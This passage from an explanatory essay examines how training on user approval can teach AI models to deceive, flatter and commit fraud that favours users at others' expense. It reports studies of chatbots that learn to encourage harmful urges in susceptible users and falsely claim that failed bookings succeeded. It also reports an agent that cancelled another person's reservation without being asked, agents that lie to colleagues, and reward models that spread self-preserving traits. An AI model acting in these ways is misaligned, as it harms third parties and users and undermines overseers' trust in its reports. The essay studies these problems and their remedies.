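Participants liked full compliance best, whichever motive they had received. Partial compliance came second, and it reduced positive reactions, such as satisfaction and willingness to use the model again, less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The motive had little effect even on how ethically appropriate participants found the answer.

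This is weak evidence of indifference to harm, because there was no one to be harmed. The participants were role-playing, and the researchers could not confirm that they stayed in character. The researchers had also screened every answer for harmful content, so even the malicious joke collector received only ordinary jokes.

Partial compliance also has a drawback as a remedy, because it works by hiding the refusal from the user. It may not protect third parties either. If the tenant asks the model to add a camera to the claim and it writes "various electronic items", the insurer could still pay for something that never existed. It would be more honest to write a strong claim for the full $900 and tell the tenant why the camera isn't in it. Of the five strategies, the closest to this is offering related information on a safer topic, which participants liked less than partial compliance.

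Zheng and colleagues also had five reward models and GPT-4o score the five strategies. The models often ranked partial compliance as the worst way to decline, although users preferred it to the others. When the prompt included a malicious motive, most of the reward models switched from favouring compliance to favouring refusals, but the human participants did not. On a separate set of openly harmful requests, however, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. So reward models don't simply reproduce users' preferences, and they differ in when they favour refusal.

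### Losing users to a more permissive model

Users who dislike refusals can vote against them or take their requests elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this by fitting a discrete-choice model to LMArena data. Such models are a standard way for economists to infer what people value from the options they choose. In this one, users decide whether to write a safe or a risky prompt, and then which AI model gives the best response, knowing that some may refuse.

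They found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but refused more often than open-source models. Because the proprietary models were stricter, weaker open-source competitors had a chance to win users who sent risky prompts. If a regulator required every model to follow the same moderation policy, the open-source models would lose that advantage, and the market could become more concentrated.

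This means that a developer whose assistant refuses to, for example, inflate insurance claims may lose some customers to a company whose assistant agrees, in addition to getting bad ratings. The loss seems bearable, because the stricter companies still had larger market shares. But those shares depend on the economic model's assumptions, since voters on the Arena site compare unnamed models and don't buy subscriptions. A prompt can also be risky without threatening anyone other than the user.

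### Thumbs-up for handing over a decision

In the Arena studies, the voter usually knew what the model had done. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined conversations in which users may not have noticed a problem. It covered more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

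The researchers used AI classifiers to look for what they call disempowerment potential, the potential for a conversation to leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the model's, or lead the user to act against their own values. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

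Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. The same pattern appeared across subject areas. But the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask for a ready-made message and get one may just be pleased that the model did what they asked.

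Ratings fell well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. Some had sent a message drafted by Claude and then told it "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users expressed no regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm to users once they recognise it. Harm to someone else could lower a rating only if it also affected the user, perhaps through an angry reply or a guilty conscience.

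In these conversations, Claude sometimes called third parties "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side, and some of the romantic scripts included manipulation tactics. But Sharma and colleagues measured the risk to the user, so their results don't show whether users gave higher or lower ratings to conversations that wronged a partner or relative.

The researchers also tested whether an Anthropic reward model, trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses, favoured disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit such answers and used best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each prompt. The level of disempowerment in the selected answers changed little as the number of candidates grew. The reward model had not fully absorbed the thumbs data's bias towards disempowering answers, but it did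 not correct that bias either.

### Hearing that you were right

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, examines cases in which an identifiable person usually loses out. It found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung a bag of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top-voted reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said it wasn't wrong and called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

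According to the study's October 2025 preprint, the researchers presented the models with 6,560 statements about actions that could harm the user or someone else, including deception and irresponsible behaviour. On average, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the answers that clearly took a position, which for a typical model was about 1,400 of the 6,560. The percentage combines harm to others with self-harm.

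The preprint also reports two experiments on how people react to such affirmation. In the first, 804 participants read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and imagined themselves as the poster. They then read an AI response that either affirmed what the poster had done or sided with the Reddit verdict. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an AI model set up to be either affirming or not.

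| Effect of affirmation | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |

Making amends meant apologising, putting things right or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. The *Science* version covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and reports the same overall pattern.

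Participants rated the affirming responses only about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, and each participant saw only one kind of response, so they never chose between the two. Still, they gave higher ratings to responses that made them less likely to apologise. The affirming responses also included less about the other person and their point of view, which the researchers suggest may be one reason participants became less willing to make amends. This could also have made the responses easier to like, because participants had less reason to think about the person they had hurt.

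The models seem to base their approval more on who is asking than on who is right. *When the market asks no price* cites a benchmark called ELEPHANT, in which models affirmed both sides of the same moral conflict in 48% of cases. In those cases, the same model would support either the person who owed an apology or the person who was owed one, depending on which of them asked.

In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, however, participants rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1 in more than 100,000 comparisons up to June 2026. For each comparison, they talked to two unnamed models about whatever mattered to them. Prolific nevertheless concludes that the combined ratings would teach a model to be sycophantic. This is possible in principle because a majority against a trait does not guarantee that training will make it rarer, as Shapira and colleagues showed.

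### From disliked refusals to rewarded misconduct

These studies show what users like and dislike, but none had users rate a model that had cheated someone else on their behalf.

| Ratings | Who rated | What the researchers compared | Whether anyone else was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes (Pasch; Movva and colleagues) | Visitors, on their own prompts | Refusals, toxic answers and ordinary answers | Possible with illicit requests, but not labelled |
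| Anthropic's crowdwork data (Movva and colleagues) | Paid workers, on their own prompts | Refusing or engaging with violent and illegal requests | Not labelled |
| Role-play (Zheng and colleagues) | Recruited participants with assigned motives | Four ways of declining, and full compliance | Only in the imagined motives |
| Claude feedback (Sharma and colleagues) | Users, on their own conversations | Conversations with disempowerment potential and the average | Sometimes, but the study measured risk to the user |
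| Advice on conflicts (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*) | Participants, on an imagined or real conflict | Affirming and non-affirming responses | Often, but by the person asking and not by the AI |

The illicit category in the Arena data is probably the closest existing label, but it covers illegal acts whether or not they have a victim. Even a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm would need another label showing who is harmed.

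The Arena comparisons also rarely include an honest alternative such as the truthful $900 letter. A tenant who votes for the inflated letter over a refusal may just need a letter, so training on such votes would encourage a model to assist with misuse more than to commit fraud unprompted.

The experiments on personal conflicts differ from the tenant's case in two ways. Participants who received affirmation became more convinced that they had been right, so many of them probably saw no wrongdoing to excuse, but the tenant knows that the camera never existed. Participants were also judging their own behaviour, whereas the tenant would be judging the AI's. People may defend their own actions more eagerly than a chatbot's, but the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that people also accept a lie more easily when a machine tells it.

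On Arena, the people who make harmful requests also rate the answers, and they are unlikely to be typical users. Their votes probably exaggerate how much people in general want harmful answers. But a model trained on those votes would learn how to handle harmful requests from this group alone, because users who would never ask for a fraudulent letter don't write such prompts and so never vote on the answers.

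## What models learn when user approval is the reward

A model trained on ratings from people who want harmful help might learn to give that help only to them and behave well with everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training chatbots to win the approval of simulated users.

### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

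The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as if the user had given a thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate lists of good and bad responses, so it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The updated chatbot held new conversations, the simulated users rated those, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped improving.

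| Type of conversation | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user has a harmful urge, such as gambling, drinking or stealing, and wants encouragement | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The user wants a flight, hotel, table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
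| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The chatbot behaved well almost everywhere at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned harmful behaviour, which then became more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned such behaviour.

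The simulated users approved of bad behaviour because the researchers had told them to. In the conversations about overspending, for example, the researchers specified that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many real people would approve. It does show that the chatbot's safety training was too weak to stop it from learning to do what such users reward. This surprised the researchers, because the method can only reinforce responses that the chatbot produces, and nearly all of its responses were harmless at first.

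### Learning whom to encourage

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot could see notes on each user, which described these susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as able to make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

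In two conversations from a run in which 10% of users were susceptible, an exhausted man who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take a little to get through the working week. His message was the same in both, as was his history apart from the notes. The chatbot told him to take the drug when the notes described him as too dependent on its guidance, but suggested exercise and meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

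The chatbot could also learn from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In another run, half the users were susceptible and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned harmful behaviour even faster. When it had no notes and every conversation opened the same way, it had to work out from the user's replies which kind of user it was talking to. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

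A sensible majority of users may not protect third parties if the model can tell which users would welcome misconduct. Suppose 2% of tenants write in a way that shows they would welcome an inflated insurance claim, and they choose the inflated letter over the truthful one 90% of the time. The other 98% choose it 10% of the time. The pooled ratings strongly favor the truthful letter, so a model that couldn't tell the tenants apart would learn to inflate claims less often. If it can tell them apart, the amplification formula applies to each group separately. From a starting rate of 5% and at a $\beta$ of 2, inflation would rise to 81% for the receptive tenants and fall below 0.1% for the rest. Across all tenants it would fall from 5% to 1.7%, so a developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement.

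Models can target users more easily than paid annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users who rate their own conversations have already given the model information about themselves.

### From users as victims to users who gain

In most of these conversations, the user was the one harmed, such as a gambler who lost money or a traveller who had no flight. The booking lies also don't meet the visibility condition for user-favouring misconduct, because the user couldn't see that the tool had failed.

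A few of the therapy conversations had victims other than the user, since theft and violence were two of the twelve topics. Conversations about gambling could also involve theft. In one, a pharmacist was thinking of stealing medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and recommended keeping a close eye on the inventory and replacing what was missing, so that nobody would notice. The pharmacy would bear the loss, and the user could see what the chatbot was recommending. But the theft was the pharmacist's idea, which makes this closer to misuse than to a chatbot adding a camera unprompted. Williams and colleagues also don't report separately how training affected conversations in which a third party would be harmed.

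The claim that a model would learn to cheat insurers in the same way is therefore an inference. It seems reasonable because the reward depended only on the simulated user's rating, not on who got hurt. But many real tenants may object to fraud, and safety training may have taught some models to avoid fraud more firmly than flattery.

### Safety data and a judge that filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback while preventing the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety data, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

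Adding the safety data also made the problem harder to find, because chatbots that still encouraged harmful urges then scored better on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Even without that data, the trained chatbots often scored about the same on these tests as they had before training, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible. The researchers think the tests missed the problem because they didn't contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

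The second attempt used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a list of principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge recognised most of the bad responses, but the chatbot learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that passed.

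In the booking conversations, the filter replaced one kind of deception with another. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination. The judge let many of these conversations through, although it could see that the tool had failed and its instructions listed hiding such an error as an example of deception.

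A filter for insurance letters could have the same weakness. A judge that has the tenant's message can easily spot a letter that claims a camera the tenant never mentioned. If the judge removed those letters, tenants could still reward letters that overvalued the laptop, and the judge might not know what the laptop was worth.

### Dishonesty outside the training conversations

A model that learns to please one group of users may also become less honest in other situations. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* with another simulated therapy service. GPT-4o-mini played both "benign" and "biased" users, such as an office worker with a history of alcoholism who wanted to start binge drinking again. After each conversation, the simulated user rated how satisfying the responses were.

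The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own conversations in two ways. One method used only the 10,000 conversations users had rated highest, and the other, KTO, also used the 10,000 rated lowest as negative examples. They tested the resulting models on DeceptionBench, a benchmark that puts models in tempting situations and checks whether their answers contradict their reasoning. The table shows how often the models deceived. The rate before this training was 26.9%.

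| Share of biased users | Trained on the highest-rated conversations | Trained with KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

Deception was about three percentage points higher with 10% biased users than with none. Chance may account for some of this small difference, since the rates were lower again with 20% biased users. The rise is more convincing in the first column, where it reaches almost nine points when all users are biased. On part of a second benchmark, MASK, the honesty score fell from 47.8 to 44.9 with the first method and from 48.0 to 41.4 with KTO when only 5% of users were biased.

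MASK is relevant because some of its lies hurt third parties. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model knows that an investigation found harmful substances in a product but tells customers that the product is healthy, which benefits the seller and puts the customers at risk. The simulated therapy users never rated anything like this. However, MASK scores combine many kinds of lies, so they can't show how much of the decline came from lies that benefited one person at another's expense.

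### Approval as a reward in real products

Simulated users act as instructed, but Meta and OpenAI have also trained chatbots on real users' reactions. Han and colleagues at Meta trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to a heart-emoji reward model, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. The team then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts and the 0.3 version received 28% more.

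Users evidently liked what the training produced, but the chatbots' scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Helpfulness fell further when hearts had more weight, while safety fell by a similar amount in both versions. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the chatbot began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" They also tried to remove training examples that taught the reward model to dislike proper refusals, but this made little difference. The experiment shows that even a modest weight on user reactions can change a real product. It didn't measure whether the chatbot treated third parties worse.

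A reward model can also mispredict what users like. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, far more than usual. But about as many people used it as before, and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had optimised too hard and decided to keep these win rates below 65%. A limit like this reduces optimisation pressure, so it would slow the spread of misconduct that users like but wouldn't reverse it.

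OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had more serious consequences. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

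The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data were one of several changes. OpenAI had also altered how the model used memory and newer data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the data contributed.

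OpenAI had several chances to catch the model's sycophancy before launch. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and liked it, but this trial could hardly have exposed the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

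After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even if users liked the model. That last change could help third parties if the company tests for deception that benefits the user.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This makes sense for flattery, which users may come to regret, but it would do less about misconduct that benefits them. A tenant who received $1,500 from an insurer for a camera that never existed will probably be just as satisfied a year later, unless the insurer finds out.

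### Misconduct that comes with better work

Because labels don't record why a response won, training can reinforce even misconduct that raters dislike if it tends to appear in the better response. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this effect in *Alignment Tampering* with a harmless trait, the tendency to mention the word "AI".

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to link the word "AI" with quality. When a prompt contained "can you", the model was supposed to respond half the time with a good answer that mentioned AI, and otherwise with a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. Only the best answer mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the worst answer did in 0.1%. In a survey of human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

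When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But a reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%.

Hahm and colleagues also used best-of-N selection to test nine less innocent traits, including sexist claims, brand promotion and attempts by the model to preserve itself. All nine became more common. Even when answers with the word were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised its frequency from 11% to 33%. When they were no better, the word did not become more common. In another test, the researchers added pairs in which only the winner mentioned AI to ordinary preference data, and the effect appeared when such pairs made up just 5% of the data.

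With the insurance letters, independent raters could therefore end up encouraging fraud they disapprove of. Suppose they choose the inflated letter only 30% of the time when both letters are equally well written, and choose a well-written letter over a clumsy one 80% of the time when both are truthful. If these two effects add up in the reward, and every inflated letter is well written while every truthful one is clumsy, the inflated letter wins 63% of the time. At a $\beta$ of 5, training would then raise the share of inflated letters from 5% to 44%. If the truthful letters were equally well written, training would nearly eliminate inflated letters.

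Better reward models may not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models built by other teams, all of which preferred answers without the word "AI" when the content was similar. The models still selected more and more answers with the word, because those answers were better. Three designs meant to make reward models more robust also failed. One let the word spread to every answer, and the other two slowed its spread but also held back the improvement in quality.

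The researchers deliberately created the link between the word and quality, and they say it remains an open question whether ordinary training produces such links. There is a plausible reason to expect one for misconduct that favours the user. A lie can help an assistant get the refund or appointment the user asked for, and a user who sees only the result will give the assistant a thumbs-up. The user hasn't approved of the lie or even seen it, but the training data will look the same as if they had.

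### Agents that mislead others for their user

AI models increasingly act as agents that send messages and make arrangements for their users, so they deal directly with third parties. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) mentions a case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent did so by cancelling another member's reservation, which the man hadn't requested and the agent couldn't undo.

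To study such conflicts, the researchers simulated a company where four employees let AI agents decide who would work on which of two projects. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had each told a friend in confidence that they wanted to avoid a colleague, Bob, because he had harassed people and made sexist comments. One of them had to work with him, and both were better qualified for his project than for the other. Their agents could read the private messages but had been told not to reveal anything from them. Another agent kept asking for reasons. An agent trying to keep its employee away from Bob could lie, reveal the secret, refuse to explain or give in.

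The main results cover 140 agents running on seven freely available models. Of these, 135 tried to get their employee onto the project without Bob, and 107 of those misled their colleagues. None had been told to deceive anyone. Of the 107, 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was very well prepared for the other project. The other 66 said only true things but presented a substitute reason as the real one. About half of the agents that made false claims first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false, and nearly all of these then talked themselves out of the objection. In a variant with 100 agents, telling them never to lie on the employee's behalf didn't reduce false claims. Thirty made false claims with that instruction, compared with 28 without it.

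Two commercial models lied outright less often. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 4 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 20, though Claude often gave misleading reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol said nothing deceptive in 11 of the 20 cases. But in a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol could accept a meeting that clashed with Bob's and then present the clashing meeting as fixed. It used this excuse in 8 of 10 runs. When the employee had no wish to avoid Bob, agents usually just asked to move the meeting.

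If Alice's agent succeeded, Carol had to work with Bob. In some versions of the experiment, Alice and Carol had already discussed the problem. In 105 runs, Alice's agent read that conversation and then wrote to Carol. It often took her into account, and in 74 of these runs it made some cooperative gesture, such as assuring her of its support. In 26 others, it pressed her to take the project with Bob and made no such gesture, even though the conversation had shown what this would mean for her.

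This is still much less serious than insurance fraud. Wanting to avoid a harasser is legitimate, and many people would forgive a white lie told to keep the reason private. The researchers also deliberately removed the easy alternatives to lying. Taraz and colleagues caution that the rates come from a single scenario and may not apply elsewhere.

The experiment also does not show that user ratings caused the deception. It did not compare models before and after training on ratings, and no user rated the agents. The agents may have learned office excuses from human writing, or may have been trying to follow conflicting instructions. The instructions clearly had some influence, since 38% of the agents avoided deception when their instructions didn't mention confidentiality, but only 20% did when they were told to keep private messages secret.

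Ratings could nevertheless reinforce such behaviour in future. Taraz and colleagues note that the agents' explanations sound plausible and the outcome usually suits the user, who then has little reason to check how the agent achieved it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that later rewards for breaking rules can override the character a model learned in earlier training, so firmly established principles may not be enough for a model to resist this pressure.

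## Changing who rates and what they are asked

A developer who doesn't want a model to learn fraud from tenants' ratings can have other people rate the letters or ask the raters a different question. Both changes leave the reward model and the training procedure unchanged, so they can help only if the new ratings favour the truthful letter.

### Letting someone else choose

An independent annotator reads the tenant's message and both letters, then picks one of the letters. The annotator gains nothing from the camera and so has no financial motive. The dice experiments also gave some reason to expect annotators to be stricter than tenants.

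Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might favour a sycophantic answer that endorses a user's false belief. The answer may seem kinder, which can sway even a rater who knows the belief is false. Or the rater may hold the same false belief, which they call self-agreement. People usually share the beliefs in the prompts they write, so if self-agreement matters much, self-rating should produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent rating. Shapira and colleagues present this as an untested conjecture, and nobody else seems to have published a test of it. Existing datasets can't settle it because they differ in much more than who wrote the prompts. For instance, Arena voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers all rated answers to their own prompts, but Arena votes favoured agreement with invalid claims far more strongly.

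Even if the conjecture is wrong and annotators are as fond of flattery as users, independent rating could still help against fraud. The tenant doesn't hold a false belief about the camera, and an annotator who has no reason to want the $1,500 might reject the inflated letter.

In one experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), crowdworkers compared two answers to a user who believed a common misconception, which the crowdworkers had not written themselves. One answer endorsed the misconception and the other corrected it helpfully. Five people judged each pair, and they tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 had a similar weakness, favouring the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest ones. Having no stake in an answer doesn't help a rater who can't tell whether it is true,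 and an annotator may not know, for instance, what a three-year-old laptop is worth.

Annotators may also take the user's side out of sympathy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people rated affirming responses higher whether they discussed a conflict of their own or only imagined being in one, so a real stake was evidently not necessary. Asking annotators which output they would rather receive, as OpenAI's old tie-breaker did, could therefore bring back part of the bias that independent rating is supposed to remove.

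Some annotators will still have interests similar to the tenant's. They may rent a flat, resent their own insurer or, if the request is political, support the same party as the user. Suppose annotators who sympathise with the tenant choose the inflated letter 60% of the time, as tenants do, and the others choose it 20% of the time. If a quarter of all annotators sympathise, the overall rate is 30%, and strong training nearly eliminates inflation. If three quarters do, the rate is 50%, and the ratings no longer discourage inflation.

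A developer could try to recruit a better mix of raters, but the effect is hard to predict. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) trained models to predict people's views on fairness and found that it mattered a good deal which group had supplied the labels. But a model trained on one group's labels was usually no better than the others at predicting that group's views. All the models did better on some groups, such as people aged 38 and over.

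Independent raters can also misjudge what users want. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) asked crowdworkers to guess other people's preferences in 300 cases, and they were often wrong. An annotator might mark down a blunt letter that the tenant had good reason to want. Developers who use independent raters therefore learn less about what users like but get a more neutral view of the camera.

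### Asking about harm separately

Asking raters a separate question about harm could reveal objections that an overall rating misses, like those of the partisans who disapproved of their party's deception but liked the party no less.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early attempt. In one task, Anthropic's crowdworkers asked the model for help with ordinary writing, questions or plans, and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more* harmful response. The researchers reversed the choices from the second task in training, so the assistant learned to avoid the responses the crowdworkers had picked.

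Judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture worked better, and larger reward models were less sensitive to its proportions. Policies trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than policies trained on both.

However, each conversation belonged to only one task. The tenant's ordinary request for help with a claim would have gone into the helpfulness data, so the letter would not have appeared in the harm data and nobody would have had to say which response was more harmful. Crowdworkers told to prefer honest responses might still have objected to the camera. The researchers also suspected that their harm data were better for exploring bad behaviour than for teaching good behaviour, because crowdworkers kept choosing the worse response and the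 conversations became steadily more harmful.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators which of two responses was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. They fitted a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the harm judgements, then trained the policy to earn a high reward while keeping the cost below a limit. A rater could call the inflated letter both more helpful and more harmful. The harm judgement would then still be used to train the cost model, even if the rater preferred the inflated letter overall.

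The more recent *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* goes further, recommending a separate process for each quality a developer cares about, with its own annotators, instructions and way of combining the answers. It cites a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues as evidence that labels for separate aspects of a response outperform a single overall label. This is encouraging for model quality in general, but it offers little evidence on whether such labels reduce misconduct that benefits the raters.

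Raters still have an interest in the answers when the questions are separated. A tenant may decide that a large insurer can afford $1,500 and that the letter harms nobody. Miazek and Bocian found that personal gain also influences moral judgements, so if the tenant answers both questions, the cost model may learn part of the bias.

The wording of rating instructions could make raters more or less likely to approve of misconduct that benefits users. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, instructions such as OpenAI's 2022 request to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" don't specify whether annotators should apply company policy, their own values or the community's. The paper contrasts questions about what an annotator knows with questions about what the system should be allowed to do. For the insurance letters, a developer could ask, "Does this letter list anything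 the tenant did not lose?" That question has a correct answer, whatever the rater thinks of insurers. But it would not cover a misleading reference or a hard bargain, and the paper itself calls for experiments on how much instructions affect annotators.

A developer still has to decide how much the answers about harm should count. With a single overall rating, each rater makes that decision instead.

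### Choosing a rule without knowing who will gain

People who don't know what position they will hold can't tailor the rules to suit themselves. John Rawls called this condition a "veil of ignorance". *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with rules for an AI assistant.

Each participant joined a group of four who earned money by harvesting trees. The other three were computer bots, although in most of the studies the researchers presented them as people. Each member had a field, and some fields had many more trees than others. An AI assistant could help with the harvest, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged. A control group knew which field they had when they chose.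 The others chose behind the veil and found out afterwards.

| Study | What was different | People recruited | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Participants played a real-time harvesting game | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
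| 5 | The principles were called only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. A ratio of 2.6 would raise the share who help from 50% to 72%. The two largest studies found smaller effects than the first, and their estimates are probably more reliable.

The researchers then moved participants to a random new field and asked what they would choose in another, hypothetical round. In Study 2, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have lost out under that principle. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil chose the principle again, compared with 30% of the control group. Of the people behind the veil who had chosen the largest total harvest, only 29% repeated that choice when it no longer benefited them.

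Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to fairness. In Study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their decision accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political orientation. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have cited fairness to justify a choice they had made for other reasons.

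A tenant with a burst pipe can't forget who will get the money, so the veil has to be applied before the claim. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders and passes all its losses on to them. A false claim of $1,500 then costs each policyholder $1.50, so the person who made it gains $1,498.50. Someone who doesn't know which of the 1,000 will have the burst pipe has an expected gain of zero from a rule that allows inflated claims. The same is true with a million policyholders, so the veil removes the financial motive even when each person's share of the loss is too small to notice.

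People behind the veil might still not choose honesty. Participants in the harvesting studies tended to help whoever was worst off, and a tenant in a flooded flat may look worse off than an insurance company. A principle of helping the disadvantaged could therefore favour claiming for the invented camera. The studies offered only two principles, both legitimate ways to share out help, and neither involved lying. A developer would have to ask directly whether assistants should invent losses.

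Study 5 also suggests that people need to know what the principles mean. When participants saw only bar charts of the outcomes, labeled "A" and "B", the veil had no detectable effect on their choices. A developer should therefore describe the conduct ("the assistant adds items that the policyholder never owned") instead of just showing a table of payouts.

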